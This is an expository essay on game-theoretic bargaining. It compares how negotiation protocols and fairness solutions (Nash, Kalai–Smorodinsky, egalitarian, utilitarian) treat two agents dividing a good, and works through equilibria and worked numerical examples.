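# Fairness in Bargaining Equilibria: What a Protocol Can Guarantee Self-Interested Agents

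## What does a protocol fix, and what does it leave to the agents?

Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that studies how agents divide a gain they can only secure together. An employer and a union both lose from a strike, and two states both gain from trade, but in each case many agreements would be better for both sides than none, and the sides prefer different ones. John Nash gave the subject its modern form in 1950. Since then, some researchers have looked for the one division that satisfies reasonable principles, and others have studied which outcomes self-interested agents reach under given negotiation rules.

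A protocol is a set of rules that fixes who may do what and when, and which outcome follows. It does not fix what the agents want or which of the permitted moves they choose. A designer can change only the rules, so the question is how equal a division those rules can secure if every agent cares only about its own payoff.

### Ann, Bob and one unit of a good

Ann and Bob can share one unit of a divisible good if they agree on how to divide it. Ann gets the share x and Bob gets the rest. Ann's utility is x and Bob's is 2√(1 − x). If they fail to agree, both get 0.

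Utility is a number that represents an agent's preferences, including preferences over lotteries. Bob's square root gets its meaning from how he ranks lotteries. A sure quarter of the good is worth 2√0.25 = 1 to him. A coin toss between the whole unit and nothing is worth half of 2 on average, which is also 1, so he finds the two equally good. Ann values the quarter at 0.25 and the toss at 0.5, so she would take the toss. Following John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, Nash (1950) builds utility from such choices in *The Bargaining Problem*. If a person ranks all prospects consistently, including lotteries, there is a utility function whose value for any lottery is the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes.

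On a graph with Ann's utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical, the possible divisions form a curve. It starts at (0, 2), where Bob has everything, falls gently through (0.5, 1.41) at the equal split and (0.75, 1) at three quarters for Ann, then drops steeply to (1, 0). The points under the curve are feasible too, since Ann and Bob can throw some of the good away or agree to a lottery. The origin is the disagreement point, the pair of utilities they get without an agreement. Either of them alone can bring about disagreement, but reaching any other point takes both. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, stresses this asymmetry. In his running example, which has almost the same shape, the European Union and a candidate country bargain over a tariff, one with linear and one with square-root utility.

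An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no other feasible outcome makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Tossing a coin for the whole unit is inefficient because it gives (0.5, 1), while the equal split gives Ann the same 0.5 and Bob 1.41. An outcome is individually rational when each agent gets at least what it would get by staying out. These are the two standard minimum requirements on an agreement, but in this example they exclude no division, not even one that gives Ann the entire unit. Every point on the curve is efficient and gives both agents at least 0, which is what they would get by staying out.

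### Why the two utilities have no common scale

Doubling Bob's utility function or adding 5 to it changes none of his choices. With 2√(1 − x) + 5, the sure quarter is worth 6, and the coin toss is worth the average of 7 and 5, which is also 6. Nash notes that if u represents a person's preferences, then so does au + b for any positive a. Squaring Bob's utility, however, would turn it into 4(1 − x), which values the coin toss at 2 and the quarter at 1, so he would now prefer the coin toss. The zero and unit of a utility function are therefore arbitrary, but its curvature reflects the agent's preferences.

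Rescaling Bob's utility is harmless as long as he is compared only with himself, but it can change whether he or Ann seems worse off. At the equal split Ann has 0.5 and Bob has 1.41, so Bob seems to be ahead. If his utility is written as 0.2√(1 − x), which represents the same preferences, he has 0.14 and seems to be behind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that comparisons between people have no meaning when each person's utility can be rescaled and shifted separately. *On interpersonal utility theory* (1971) adds that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of personal preference does not depend on such comparisons being possible, so they cannot be derived from it. Comparing people therefore requires an added assumption. If everyone's utility must be rescaled by the same factor, gains can be compared between people, and if the shift must also be the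 same, levels can be compared too.

Without settling that debate, we can still tell whether an agent gains anything. Nash sets each agent's utility at the disagreement point to zero, which leaves only the unit free, and zero stays zero in every unit. For gains above zero, we can also use a workable convention, which is to measure each agent's gain as a fraction of the largest gain it could get. Ann's largest gain is 1 and Bob's is 2, so at share x Ann scores x and Bob scores √(1 − x), and the arbitrary factor of 2 drops out.

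Scoring each person's favourite outcome as 1 is only a convention. Someone whose favourite meal is cheap and someone satisfied only by caviar both score 1 when they get their favourites, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether it is fair to treat them as equally well off. The convention is still good enough for comparing how different protocols affect the same two people.

### Strategies and equilibria

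Agents are sometimes free to ignore a protocol's instructions. Under the internet's congestion rule, for example, a computer should raise its sending rate slowly and cut it sharply when the line fills up, but a user can install software that always sends at full speed. Domingo-Ferrer, Soria-Comas and Ciobotaru (2015), in *Co-Utility*, give payoffs for two senders. If both obey, each gets a bandwidth of 2. If one cheats, the cheat gets 3 and the other gets 1, and if both cheat, each gets 1. When both obey, either can gain by cheating, so the rule is not self-enforcing, meaning that agents would not follow it out of self-interest alone.

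Predicting what happens instead requires two more concepts. A strategy is an agent's complete plan, with a move for every situation the rules allow. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. With the two senders' payoffs, mutual cheating is an equilibrium. The outcome in which one cheats and the other keeps obeying is also an equilibrium, because the obedient sender would still get 1 if it cheated too. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues overlook this second equilibrium when they conclude that both will cheat.

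Ann and Bob also have more than one equilibrium under a very simple protocol, called the matching protocol here. Without seeing the other's note, each writes down either "three quarters to Ann" or "one quarter to Ann". If the notes match, they divide the good that way. If the notes differ, both get nothing. Both writing "three quarters to Ann" is an equilibrium, and so is both writing "one quarter to Ann", because anyone who deviates alone makes the notes differ. The first gives Ann a utility of 0.75 and Bob 1, and the second gives Ann 0.25 and Bob 1.73.

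There is also a third equilibrium, in which both choose at random. Ann is willing to randomise only if her two notes do equally well on average. If Bob writes "three quarters to Ann" with probability q, then 0.75q must equal 0.25(1 − q), so q = 1/4. The same calculation for Bob gives a probability of 0.63 that Ann writes it. The notes then clash 57 per cent of the time. Ann's expected payoff is 0.19 and Bob's is 0.63. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, but both do worse than in either of the equilibria where they agree.

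Timing can change the outcome. Keep the same two divisions, but let Ann openly propose one and let Bob accept or refuse, with nothing for either if he refuses. Bob's strategy must now include an answer to each possible proposal. Suppose he plans to accept the division that gives Ann a quarter and refuse the one that gives her three quarters. Ann's best reply is to propose the quarter, and neither gains by deviating, so this is a Nash equilibrium. However, it rests on a threat that Bob would not carry out. If Ann did propose three quarters for herself, he would accept, because accepting gives him a utility of 1 and refusing gives him 0.

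Reinhard Selten's refinement, subgame-perfect equilibrium, removes such cases. It requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, which rules out equilibria that depend on empty threats. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium under the take-it-or-leave-it protocol, Ann proposes three quarters for herself, and Bob would accept either proposal. Bob gets a quarter because the protocol bans greedier proposals, and his right to refuse doesn't help him here.

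### What the agents know about each other

So far Ann and Bob have known each other's preferences. This is called complete information, and Nash's 1950 model explicitly assumes it. Under private information, an agent knows something about its own preferences or prospects that the others do not.

Suppose there is an even chance that Bob has a rival offer of 0.36 of a unit of the same good, which he can take if talks with Ann fail. It would be worth 2√0.36 = 1.2 to him. Bob knows whether he has the offer, but Ann knows only the odds. Under the take-it-or-leave-it protocol, if Bob has the offer, he refuses a quarter of the unit, worth 1, and accepts three quarters, worth 1.73. If Ann proposes three quarters for herself, Bob accepts only when he has no rival offer, so she expects 0.375. If she proposes a quarter for herself, she gets 0.25 for certain. She therefore proposes three quarters, and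 the talks fail whenever Bob has the rival offer, although the other division would have left both of them better off than failure does. With complete information, Ann would have asked for a quarter when Bob had the rival offer, and only then.

According to Mäler's *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 Nobel prize in economics, theorists had thought games with private information intractable until John Harsanyi showed how to analyse them in the late 1960s. His method gives each agent a private "type", drawn from a probability distribution that everybody knows, and requires each type's strategy to be the best one on average given that distribution. Private information also gives agents a second way to pursue their own interests. When a protocol uses their reports about their preferences, they have a reason to shade those reports.

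### The equity guarantee

The question can now be put exactly. Take a protocol, an equilibrium concept and a common scale for gains. In each equilibrium, find the agent with the smallest expected gain over the disagreement point. The smallest such number across all equilibria is the protocol's equity guarantee, what the worst-off agent is sure to get:

equity guarantee = the minimum, over all equilibria e and all agents i, of agent i's gain in e

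For the matching protocol, with gains as fractions of each agent's largest possible gain, the numbers are these.

| Equilibrium | Ann's gain | Bob's gain | Worse-off agent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write "three quarters to Ann" | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both write "one quarter to Ann" | 0.25 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| Both randomise | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.19 |

The guarantee is 0.19, on a scale where no division of the unit could give the worse-off agent more than about 0.62. The take-it-or-leave-it protocol guarantees 0.50 if agents disregard empty threats and 0.25 if any Nash equilibrium might occur, so a guarantee always depends on the equilibrium concept assumed.

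The matching protocol does not guarantee the 0.50 in the top row. That figure holds in one equilibrium, and Bob prefers another. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues observe that equilibrium notions in general do not determine which of several equilibria will emerge. According to *Equilibria in Quantitative Concurrent Games* (2018), judging a game by its best equilibrium assumes that the players will follow a suggested one. The paper includes a two-player game whose best equilibrium has a fixed cost while others are arbitrarily bad.

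Computer scientists made the same choice for total welfare. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999), in *Worst-case equilibria*, proposed the price of anarchy, the ratio between the worst Nash equilibrium and the social optimum. *Diversity-seeking Jump Games in Networks* (2023) pairs this pessimistic measure with an optimistic one, the price of stability, which uses the best equilibrium. Both usually add up the agents' utilities, which requires a common unit that Ann and Bob lack. The closest measure to the equity guarantee is the egalitarian price of anarchy in *Opinion Dynamics for Utility Maximizing Agents* (2024), which compares the cost to the worst-performing agent in the worst equilibrium with the lowest cost achievable. Because it is a ratio, it can look excellent even where the best achievable outcome is poor, whereas the equity guarantee is the amount itself.

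The rules alone secure only 0.19, the value in the worst equilibrium, even though that randomising equilibrium looks fragile. If a mediator announced "three quarters to Ann" and each agent expected the other to comply, both would comply and achieve the 0.50. But the mediator could have announced "one quarter to Ann" with equal success, so the 0.50 depends on the announcement and the agents' trust in it.

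The test may also be too lenient. A Nash equilibrium presupposes that agents have correct expectations about what the others will do, and they have to get those expectations from somewhere. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that no adjustment process meeting a short list of basic requirements leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. An equity guarantee protects agents only once they have reached an equilibrium.

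### Recommending a division and predicting one

None of this settles which division Ann and Bob ought to choose. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1950) describes two routes to a solution. The axiomatic approach is to list general properties that a solution should have and deduce the only division that has them all. The strategic approach is to model the negotiation as a game, move by move, and look for its equilibria. For most purposes, the axiomatic solution is best treated as a recommendation and the game's equilibria as a prediction.

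Kıbrıs points out that Nash meant his axiomatic solution to describe what rational bargainers will agree on, and that reading it as advice from an arbitrator is an alternative. The same axiom can serve either purpose. Pareto efficiency, for example, is a sensible requirement for an arbitrator's recommendation, but it can also be read as a prediction that rational agents will not settle on an outcome they could both improve on. Ann and Bob, with their randomised notes, settle on such an outcome more than half the time. The axiomatic approach may assume efficiency, while the strategic approach has to derive it from the rules.

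Nash later wrote of the two approaches that "each helps to justify and clarify the other". The hope behind that remark is a protocol whose equilibria coincide with the division the axioms pick. The axioms alone cannot identify such a protocol, because in Nash's framework any two negotiations with the same feasible utilities and disagreement point must have the same solution, whatever their protocols. Ann and Bob face the same good, utilities and disagreement point whether they write secret notes or Ann makes an open proposal. Yet the worse-off of the two is sure of 0.19 with secret notes and, if nobody believes empty threats, 0.50 with an open proposal.

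## When is a division of utility fair?

The equity guarantee measures how little the worse-off agent might get under a protocol, but it does not specify what amount would be fair. Bargaining theorists have four main answers, which for Ann and Bob range from giving Ann nothing to giving her 83 per cent of the good.

### Four solutions

The Nash solution is the division that maximises the product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point. Ann and Bob both get 0 if they disagree, so the product is x times 2√(1 − x). It is largest at x = 2/3, where Ann's utility is 0.67 and Bob's is 1.15.

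Nash did not assume the product. He derived it from four axioms:

- Efficiency: the agents do not settle on an outcome if another is better for both.
- Symmetry: if swapping the two agents' utilities leaves the set of feasible outcomes unchanged, both gain the same.
- Scale invariance: changing the zero or the unit of someone's utility does not change the physical agreement.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if some options disappear but the agreed one remains, the agreement stays the same.

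Ann and Bob's problem illustrates the proof. Scale invariance lets us multiply Ann's utility by 1.5 and Bob's by 0.87, so that each has a utility of 1 at x = 2/3. On these scales, no feasible outcome gives them more than 2 in total. If they could reach every pair of utilities that adds up to 2 or less, the problem would be symmetric, so symmetry and efficiency would require 1 for each. Their real problem includes only some of those pairs, but (1, 1) is one of them, so by IIA it is the solution there too.

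*Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (Kalai and Smorodinsky, 1975) replaces one of these axioms, IIA, with individual monotonicity and arrives at a different division. Individual monotonicity requires that if new options appear and the most that Ann could hope for stays the same, Bob must not lose, and likewise with the names reversed. The resulting Kalai–Smorodinsky (KS) solution is the efficient division that gives each agent the same fraction of the largest gain it could hope for. Ann could hope for 1 and Bob for 2, so x must equal √(1 − x), which gives x = 0.618, with 0.62 for Ann and 1.24 for Bob. The philosopher David Gauthier built his theory of justice on a principle that coincides with the KS solution when there are two agents.

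The egalitarian solution is the best division in which both agents gain the same amount of utility. Setting x equal to 2√(1 − x) gives x = 0.828, so each agent gets about 0.83. Kalai (1977) gave the solution an axiomatic basis in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*. As Kıbrıs presents the result, the solution keeps symmetry and a weak form of efficiency, and adds strong monotonicity, which requires that no agent lose when the set of feasible outcomes grows. In this version, the zero of each agent's utility scale can be chosen freely, but the unit cannot.

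Myerson (1977), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility*, also derived the equal-gains rule, using a condition on bargaining in stages. Suppose Ann and Bob first divide half of the unit, then use that agreement as the disagreement point when they bargain over the whole. If they equalise gains at both stages, Ann still ends up with 0.83, because gains that are equal at each stage are also equal in total. If they use the Nash solution at both stages, she ends up with 0.61 instead of 0.67, so whoever sets the agenda can influence the result.

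The utilitarian solution maximises the sum of the utilities, x + 2√(1 − x). On these scales, any extra bit of the good adds at least as much to Bob's utility as to Ann's, so Bob gets the whole unit and a utility of 2, and Ann gets 0. Pivato (2009), in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*, cites a result by Myerson that singles out the sum for its "time independence". If Ann and Bob do not yet know which of several goods they will divide, maximising the sum leads to the same divisions whether they plan now or wait until they know.

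### What happens when Bob's scale changes

Bob's preferences are the same whether we write his utility as 2√(1 − x) or as √(1 − x). Here are the four solutions under both.

| Solution | Ann's share and utility | Bob's utility | Ann's share and utility, Bob's scale halved | Bob's utility, scale halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 0.667 | 1.155 | 0.667 | 0.577 |
| KS | 0.618 | 1.236 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
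| Egalitarian | 0.828 | 0.828 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Utilitarian | 0 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The Nash and KS solutions divide the good in the same way as before, and only the number attached to Bob's share changes. The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions shift in opposite directions, because Bob appears to get less out of each bit of the good on the halved scale. The egalitarian solution compensates him for that, so his share rises from 17 to 38 per cent. The utilitarian solution gives him less because the good appears to produce less utility in his hands, so his share falls from 100 to 25 per cent.

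Anyone who wants to equalize gains or maximize their sum must first decide how many units of Bob's utility count as equal to one unit of Ann's. *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) describes two camps. One treats utilities as von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers, which have no common unit, while the other treats them as something like willingness to pay, which does have one. On the second view, the 2 in Bob's utility function is meaningful if he would pay twice as much as Ann for the whole good. But using money as the common unit favours people who can pay more, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) reports that many philosophers think any privileged scale has moral judgments built into it.

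The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* questions whether the Nash solution avoids comparisons between people at all. If someone with linear utility took Bob's place, Ann's share would fall from two thirds to a half, so the solution depends on how her utility function differs from his. This comparison is milder, because we can learn the curvature of Bob's utility function by offering him lotteries, but no choice he makes could show that he enjoys the good twice as much as Ann does.

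Rachmilevitch also shows that these solutions are closely related. If we write Bob's utility as 1.15√(1 − x), the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions both give Ann two thirds of the good, which is the Nash division. More generally, for two agents, the Nash solution is the only continuous, scale-invariant rule that always gives each agent at least the smaller of what the egalitarian and utilitarian solutions would give it. If we replace the utilitarian solution in this condition with one that equalises how far each agent falls short of its best outcome, the KS solution is the only scale-invariant rule that meets it. With three or more agents, however, no scale-invariant rule can always give everyone at least the smaller of the egalitarian and utilitarian amounts.

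The convention of measuring gains as fractions of each agent's largest possible gain halves Bob's scale. By that measure, the worse-off agent gets 0.62 under the KS solution, 0.58 under the Nash solution, and 0.50 under an equal split of the good. The egalitarian and utilitarian solutions, computed on Bob's original scale, give that agent 0.41 and 0. The KS solution scores highest because it equalises these fractions, so its score is not an independent argument for it.

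### Should unavailable options matter?

Most of the dispute between the Nash and KS solutions concerns IIA. Suppose Ann can have at most two thirds of the good. The Nash division is still available, so by IIA it remains the solution. Ann then gets her largest possible gain, while Bob gets 58 per cent of his. Under the KS solution, the cap lowers Ann's largest possible gain, so her share drops to 0.48 and Bob's utility rises to 1.44. Both then get 72 per cent of their largest possible gains.

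Whether the cap should matter seems to depend on where it comes from. If Ann has no use for more than two thirds, it looks unfair for her to be completely satisfied while Bob makes all the concessions. But if a regulation forbids shares above two thirds, it is odd that the rule leaves her worse off, because the KS solution would have given her only 0.62 without it. Lifting the cap also hurts Bob under the KS solution, which violates strong monotonicity. The egalitarian solution has a different problem. On the original scales, Ann can't get more than 0.67, so Bob would have to throw away two thirds of his share to come down to her level.

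Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to IIA and proposed monotonicity instead. The Nash solution can violate monotonicity even when the available options clearly improve. Suppose a new option gives Ann the whole unit and leaves Bob with a by-product worth 1 to him. They can also agree to a lottery between this option and giving Bob everything. For any utility Ann gets, Bob can now get at least as much as before, and neither one's best outcome has changed. But the Nash product is now largest at the new option, so Ann gets 1 and Bob falls from 1.15 to 1. Under the KS solution, both gain, with Ann rising to 0.67 and Bob to 1.33.

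Nash defended IIA by arguing that if two people consider a division fair when they have many options, they should be willing to promise not to pursue some of the others, so losing those others should make no difference. *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Revealed Group Preferences* (Peters and Wakker, 1991) compares the bargainers' choices to a consumer's, whose purchases from different budgets reveal a preference. This comparison is a good defence of IIA if we want a group to choose consistently. It is a weaker defence of IIA as a condition of fairness, because two people with opposed interests are not one consumer, and a lost option may have been the basis of somebody's claim.

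Others keep the Nash solution and drop the axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics*, Lensberg proved in 1988 that a stability condition can replace IIA. This condition requires that if some claimants pool their portions and apply the same solution among themselves, none of them ends up worse off than before.

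In *Fair Bargains*, Mariotti concedes that IIA is not a compelling requirement on a fair arbitrator and replaces it with a principle from Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. Under this principle, the arbitrator's choice is unfair if another feasible outcome has both a higher top utility and a higher bottom utility, regardless of which person gets which. In one of Mariotti's examples, the KS solution gives the first person 0.78 and the second 0.69, although they could have had 0.725 and 0.80. The higher utility would then rise from 0.78 to 0.80 and the lower from 0.69 to 0.725, but the second person would now be better off than the first. Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant rule that always satisfies this principle, whatever the correct utility scales turn out to be.

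The proof assumes that correct scales exist even if nobody can find them. Mariotti uses a borrowed comparison with whether it was raining when Caesar crossed the Rubicon, a fact we may never establish. Someone who thinks there is no such fact about utilities has no reason to worry about violating the principle. The principle is also weak. If Bob's true utility were 0.2√(1 − x), the Nash solution would give him 0.12 and Ann 0.67, although both could have had 0.18. This doesn't violate the principle, because giving Bob more would lower the higher of the two utilities.

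### Why Bob gets only a third

Ann and Bob both want as much of the good as possible, and nothing in the example gives either a better claim to it. Yet the Nash solution gives Bob half as much as Ann. The symmetry axiom requires equal treatment only when the feasible utilities are symmetric, and Bob's curved utility makes them asymmetric here, however we scale it.

Bob's utility is curved because he dislikes risk. If it were linear, on any scale, he would get half. If his utility is (1 − x) to the power r, with r between 0 and 1, the Nash solution gives him r/(1 + r) of the good, which is a third for the square root and an eleventh for a power of 0.1. Kıbrıs cites a general 1981 theorem by Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler that an agent does better under the Nash solution when its opponent becomes more risk-averse. The same holds for the KS solution, though Bob loses less and keeps 38 per cent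 with square-root utility.

Risk matters even though an agreement on two thirds and one third involves none, because the talks could break down before an agreement is reached. Suppose Ann and Bob are about to split the good equally, and each considers holding out for another hundredth of the unit. Ann's utility would rise from 0.50 to 0.51, so she would accept a risk of breakdown of up to 2 per cent. Bob's utility would rise by only 1 per cent, so he would accept a risk of about 1 per cent. Ann can therefore press harder. At x = 2/3, both would accept a risk of about 1.5 per cent, and neither can press harder than the other. This also helps to explain why some models of bargaining over time converge to the Nash solution.

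The effect of risk aversion depends on the theory of risk used. Volij and Winter (2002), in *On risk aversion and bargaining outcomes*, replaced expected utility with Menahem Yaari's theory and found that risk aversion then affects the bargain only when the outcome itself is random. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, studied agreements that might leave someone worse off than disagreement would. A more risk-averse agent may then get better terms, presumably because it won't agree without them. Rausser and Simon (2016), in *Nash bargaining and risk aversion*, call the link between risk aversion and weak bargaining "highly fragile". They compare two agents, one of whom is more risk-averse than the other almost everywhere, but not everywhere. These exceptions don't apply to Bob, whose case satisfies the conditions of the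 standard result.

### Fairness or bargaining strength?

Ken Binmore, quoted by Mariotti, thinks it is a misunderstanding to read Nash's axioms as criteria for fair arbitration. Nash's own paper supports this view, since it explains symmetry as "equality of bargaining skill". The possible breakdown of talks also supports it, because it explains Bob's third by what he would concede under pressure. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* finds no obvious reason why a fair arbitrator should reward the agent who minds risk less.

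Those who consider the Nash solution fair can reply that Bob needs less of the good to be satisfied. A third already gives him 58 per cent of his largest gain, while a third would give Ann only 33 per cent of hers. Rachmilevitch also defends scale invariance as a principle of justice by interpreting utility as willingness to pay. On this interpretation, Ann should not get more just because Bob's willingness to pay is uniformly low. But the claim that a third satisfies Bob treats a curve derived from his choices among lotteries as a measure of his satisfaction. He may simply be afraid of ending up with nothing. In that case, giving him less penalizes him for his fear, and the bargaining-strength reading of the Nash solution seems right to me. That is no reason to discard the solution, but it is a reason not to call Bob's third fair without a further argument.

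Bargaining strength also depends on what happens if talks fail. In 1954 the philosopher Richard Braithwaite analysed a dispute between two men, Luke and Matthew, over a limited resource. Failure would be Luke's worst outcome but not Matthew's. The Nash solution gives Luke 1/14 of the resource and Matthew 13/14, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Braithwaite preferred a proportional solution, which sets gains in proportion to an independent measure of fairness and gives Luke 7/23.

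Ann would also benefit from a good alternative. If she could get 0.4 elsewhere, her share would rise from 0.67 to 0.80 under the Nash solution, from 0.62 to 0.77 under the KS solution, and from 0.83 to 0.93 under the egalitarian solution. All three solutions take the disagreement point as given and divide only the gains over it. *Thirteen Ways to Split a Cake* cites Sen's example of unemployed workers who accept terrible wages because they would otherwise starve. A rule can divide the gains from such a contract fairly and still leave the workers very poor.

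The utilitarian solution ignores the disagreement point, so a better alternative would not increase Ann's share. On the original scales, she would still get nothing, so she would walk away and take her 0.4, and Bob would lose the whole gain from agreement. Self-interested agents will accept a division only if it gives each of them at least what they could get without it, even if they obtained that alternative unfairly.

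## How unequal can an equilibrium be?

The solutions in the previous section are recommendations, and self-interested agents will follow one only if the protocol leads them to it. Under the simplest protocols, almost any division can be an equilibrium, including one that gives an agent nothing.

### The demand game

In 1953 Nash modelled negotiation as a game of simultaneous demands. Ann and Bob each demand a share of the good without seeing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole good, both get what they asked for. Otherwise, both get nothing.

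Every efficient split is a Nash equilibrium of this game. Suppose Ann demands a and Bob demands the rest, 1 − a. If Ann asks for less, she gets less. If she asks for more, the demands add up to more than 1 and she gets nothing. Bob is in the same position. The argument works for any a from 0 to 1, so a division that gives Ann 99 per cent is as stable as an equal one.

The agents are also in equilibrium when both demand everything. If Bob demands the whole unit, any positive demand from Ann clashes with his and a demand of zero gets her nothing, so she cannot gain by changing her demand. No other pair of definite demands is an equilibrium. If the demands total less than 1, either agent can gain by asking for more. If they total more than 1 and Bob has asked for less than everything, Ann can lower her demand to what he leaves and get something instead of nothing.

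The agents may also choose their demands at random. Suppose Ann asks for three quarters with probability 0.42 and Bob with probability 0.67, and otherwise each asks for a quarter. Neither can gain by deviating, yet the talks fail 28 per cent of the time, and each agent's expected utility is only that of getting a quarter for certain.

The equity guarantee of the demand game is therefore 0. Ruling out wasteful equilibria would not raise it, because giving Ann everything is efficient. Requiring subgame perfection would not raise it either, since neither agent moves after seeing what the other has done.

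### The ultimatum game

The ultimatum game is the take-it-or-leave-it protocol without the ban on greedier proposals. Ann may propose any division, and if Bob refuses, both get nothing.

We can find the subgame-perfect outcome by working backwards. Bob accepts any positive offer, because refusing would leave him with nothing. Ann foresees this and offers as little as she can. If the good comes in hundredths, she offers one hundredth, or nothing if she expects Bob to accept that too. He might, because he gets nothing either way. If the good is perfectly divisible, the only subgame-perfect outcome is that Ann offers nothing and Bob accepts. No positive offer can be her best, because Bob would also accept half of it.

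Because Bob's utility rises steeply at first, a hundredth of the good is worth 0.2 to him, or 10 per cent of his largest possible gain. If Bob were the proposer, Ann's hundredth would be worth only 1 per cent of her largest possible gain.

If empty threats are allowed, every division is an equilibrium here too. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) explains that a Nash equilibrium arises whenever the proposer offers exactly the least that the responder will accept. An equal split is therefore an equilibrium only if Bob plans to refuse anything less, and subgame perfection rules out that empty threat.

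If a coin toss decided who proposes, Ann and Bob would each have an even chance of taking everything. Each could then expect half of their largest possible gain, which would raise the equity guarantee from 0 to 0.5, although one of them would still end up with nothing.

### Repeated play

Bob might have a reason to refuse a bad offer if he expected to meet Ann again. The main result on repeated games is the folk theorem, which concerns players who repeat a game with no known last round and observe each other's moves. A player's security level is the lowest average payoff that the others can force on it when it responds as well as possible. With two players, any pair of average payoffs that the game can produce and that gives both players more than their security levels can be reached in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players are patient enough.

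The prisoner's dilemma is the standard illustration. Each cell gives the first player's payoff and then the second player's.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

Defecting earns a player 2 more than cooperating, whatever the other player does, so in a single round both defect and get 2. This payoff is also the security level, because a player who always defects never gets less.

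Suppose the players repeat a ten-round schedule. In seven rounds, both cooperate. In the other three, the first player cooperates while the second defects. The first player averages (7 × 3 + 3 × 0)/10 = 2.1, and the second averages (7 × 3 + 3 × 5)/10 = 3.6. If either departs from the schedule, both defect from then on. That threat is credible because defecting is the best reply to a player who always defects.

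The first player can gain 2 by defecting in a cooperative round, but then gives up an average of 0.1 in every later round. If the bad rounds are spread out, the schedule is an equilibrium as long as the first player values a payoff in the next round at about 97 per cent or more of the same payoff now. Under this schedule, the second player gains sixteen times as much as the first, compared with permanent defection. Permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and it is worse for both players.

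Repetition makes Bob's refusals credible in the same way. Suppose Ann and Bob play the ultimatum game every day with a fresh unit, and Ann always proposes. They expect equal splits. If Ann ever offers less, Bob refuses, and she has to offer him the whole unit every day afterwards. If he accepts the low offer, he gets nothing on any later day. Given these expectations, refusing is worth it to Bob if he values tomorrow at least half as much as today, so Ann offers half. Unfortunately, the same threats could also support very unequal splits, such as one that leaves Ann a tenth of the good or one that leaves Bob a hundredth.

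With more than two agents, a single negotiation can have just as wide a range of equilibria. *Lecture notes on Bargaining and the Nash Program* (Vartiainen, 2012) considers three or more bargainers who take turns making offers until all agree. Any division can be an equilibrium if they punish the first agent to deviate by offering that agent nothing and dividing everything equally among the others. Anyone who departs from the punishment is punished next in the same way.

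### Nash's remedy for the demand game

Nash proposed to narrow down the equilibria of the demand game by making the agents slightly unsure which demands are compatible. Suppose the amount of the good follows a bell curve centered on 1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If Ann demands a and Bob demands b, the probability p that their demands are compatible depends on the total, a + b, and falls smoothly from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the total passes 1.

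Each agent now has to weigh a larger share against a larger risk of getting nothing. Ann chooses a to maximise a × p, and Bob chooses b to maximise 2√b × p. At the best choice, the percentage gain in utility from demanding a sliver more equals the percentage fall in p. For Ann the gain per unit of the good is 1/a, and for Bob it is 1/(2b), because the square root halves it. The fall in p is the same whoever demands the extra sliver, so the two gains must be equal:

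1/a = 1/(2b), and therefore a = 2b.

Ann therefore demands twice as much as Bob. With a standard deviation of 0.05, she asks for 0.61 and he asks for 0.30. They leave about 9 per cent of the good unclaimed as a safety margin, and the talks still fail about 4 per cent of the time. With a standard deviation of 0.01, they ask for 0.65 and 0.32, and the talks fail half a per cent of the time. As the uncertainty vanishes, the demands approach two thirds and one third, which is the Nash solution.

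The result for Ann and Bob holds more generally. Let u and v be the utilities two agents demand, and let h be the probability that these demands are compatible. In equilibrium, a small percentage increase in either demand lowers h by the same percentage, so the curve of equal h has the same slope there as the curve of equal product u × v. As the uncertainty shrinks, the curves of equal h approach the edge of the feasible set, and their slopes approach its slope. The edge has the same slope as a curve of equal product only where the product is largest, so the equilibrium approaches that point.

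The remedy greatly improves the guarantee. With the larger uncertainty, Bob is the worse off of the two and expects 53 per cent of his largest gain. This figure rises towards 58 per cent as the uncertainty shrinks to zero. A designer could write the uncertainty into the rules by announcing that the permitted total will be drawn at random from a range just below 1.

But the agents have to agree on the probabilities and know each other's utilities, or they cannot work out what the other will demand. The probability that their demands are compatible also has to fall smoothly as the total demanded rises. If the amount of the good is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 1.1, this probability is constant until the demands total 1, then abruptly starts to fall. Every division of one unit that gives Ann at least 0.1 and Bob at least 0.05 is then still an equilibrium. Slight uncertainty is therefore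 not enough, because the exact shape of the probability distribution also matters a good deal.

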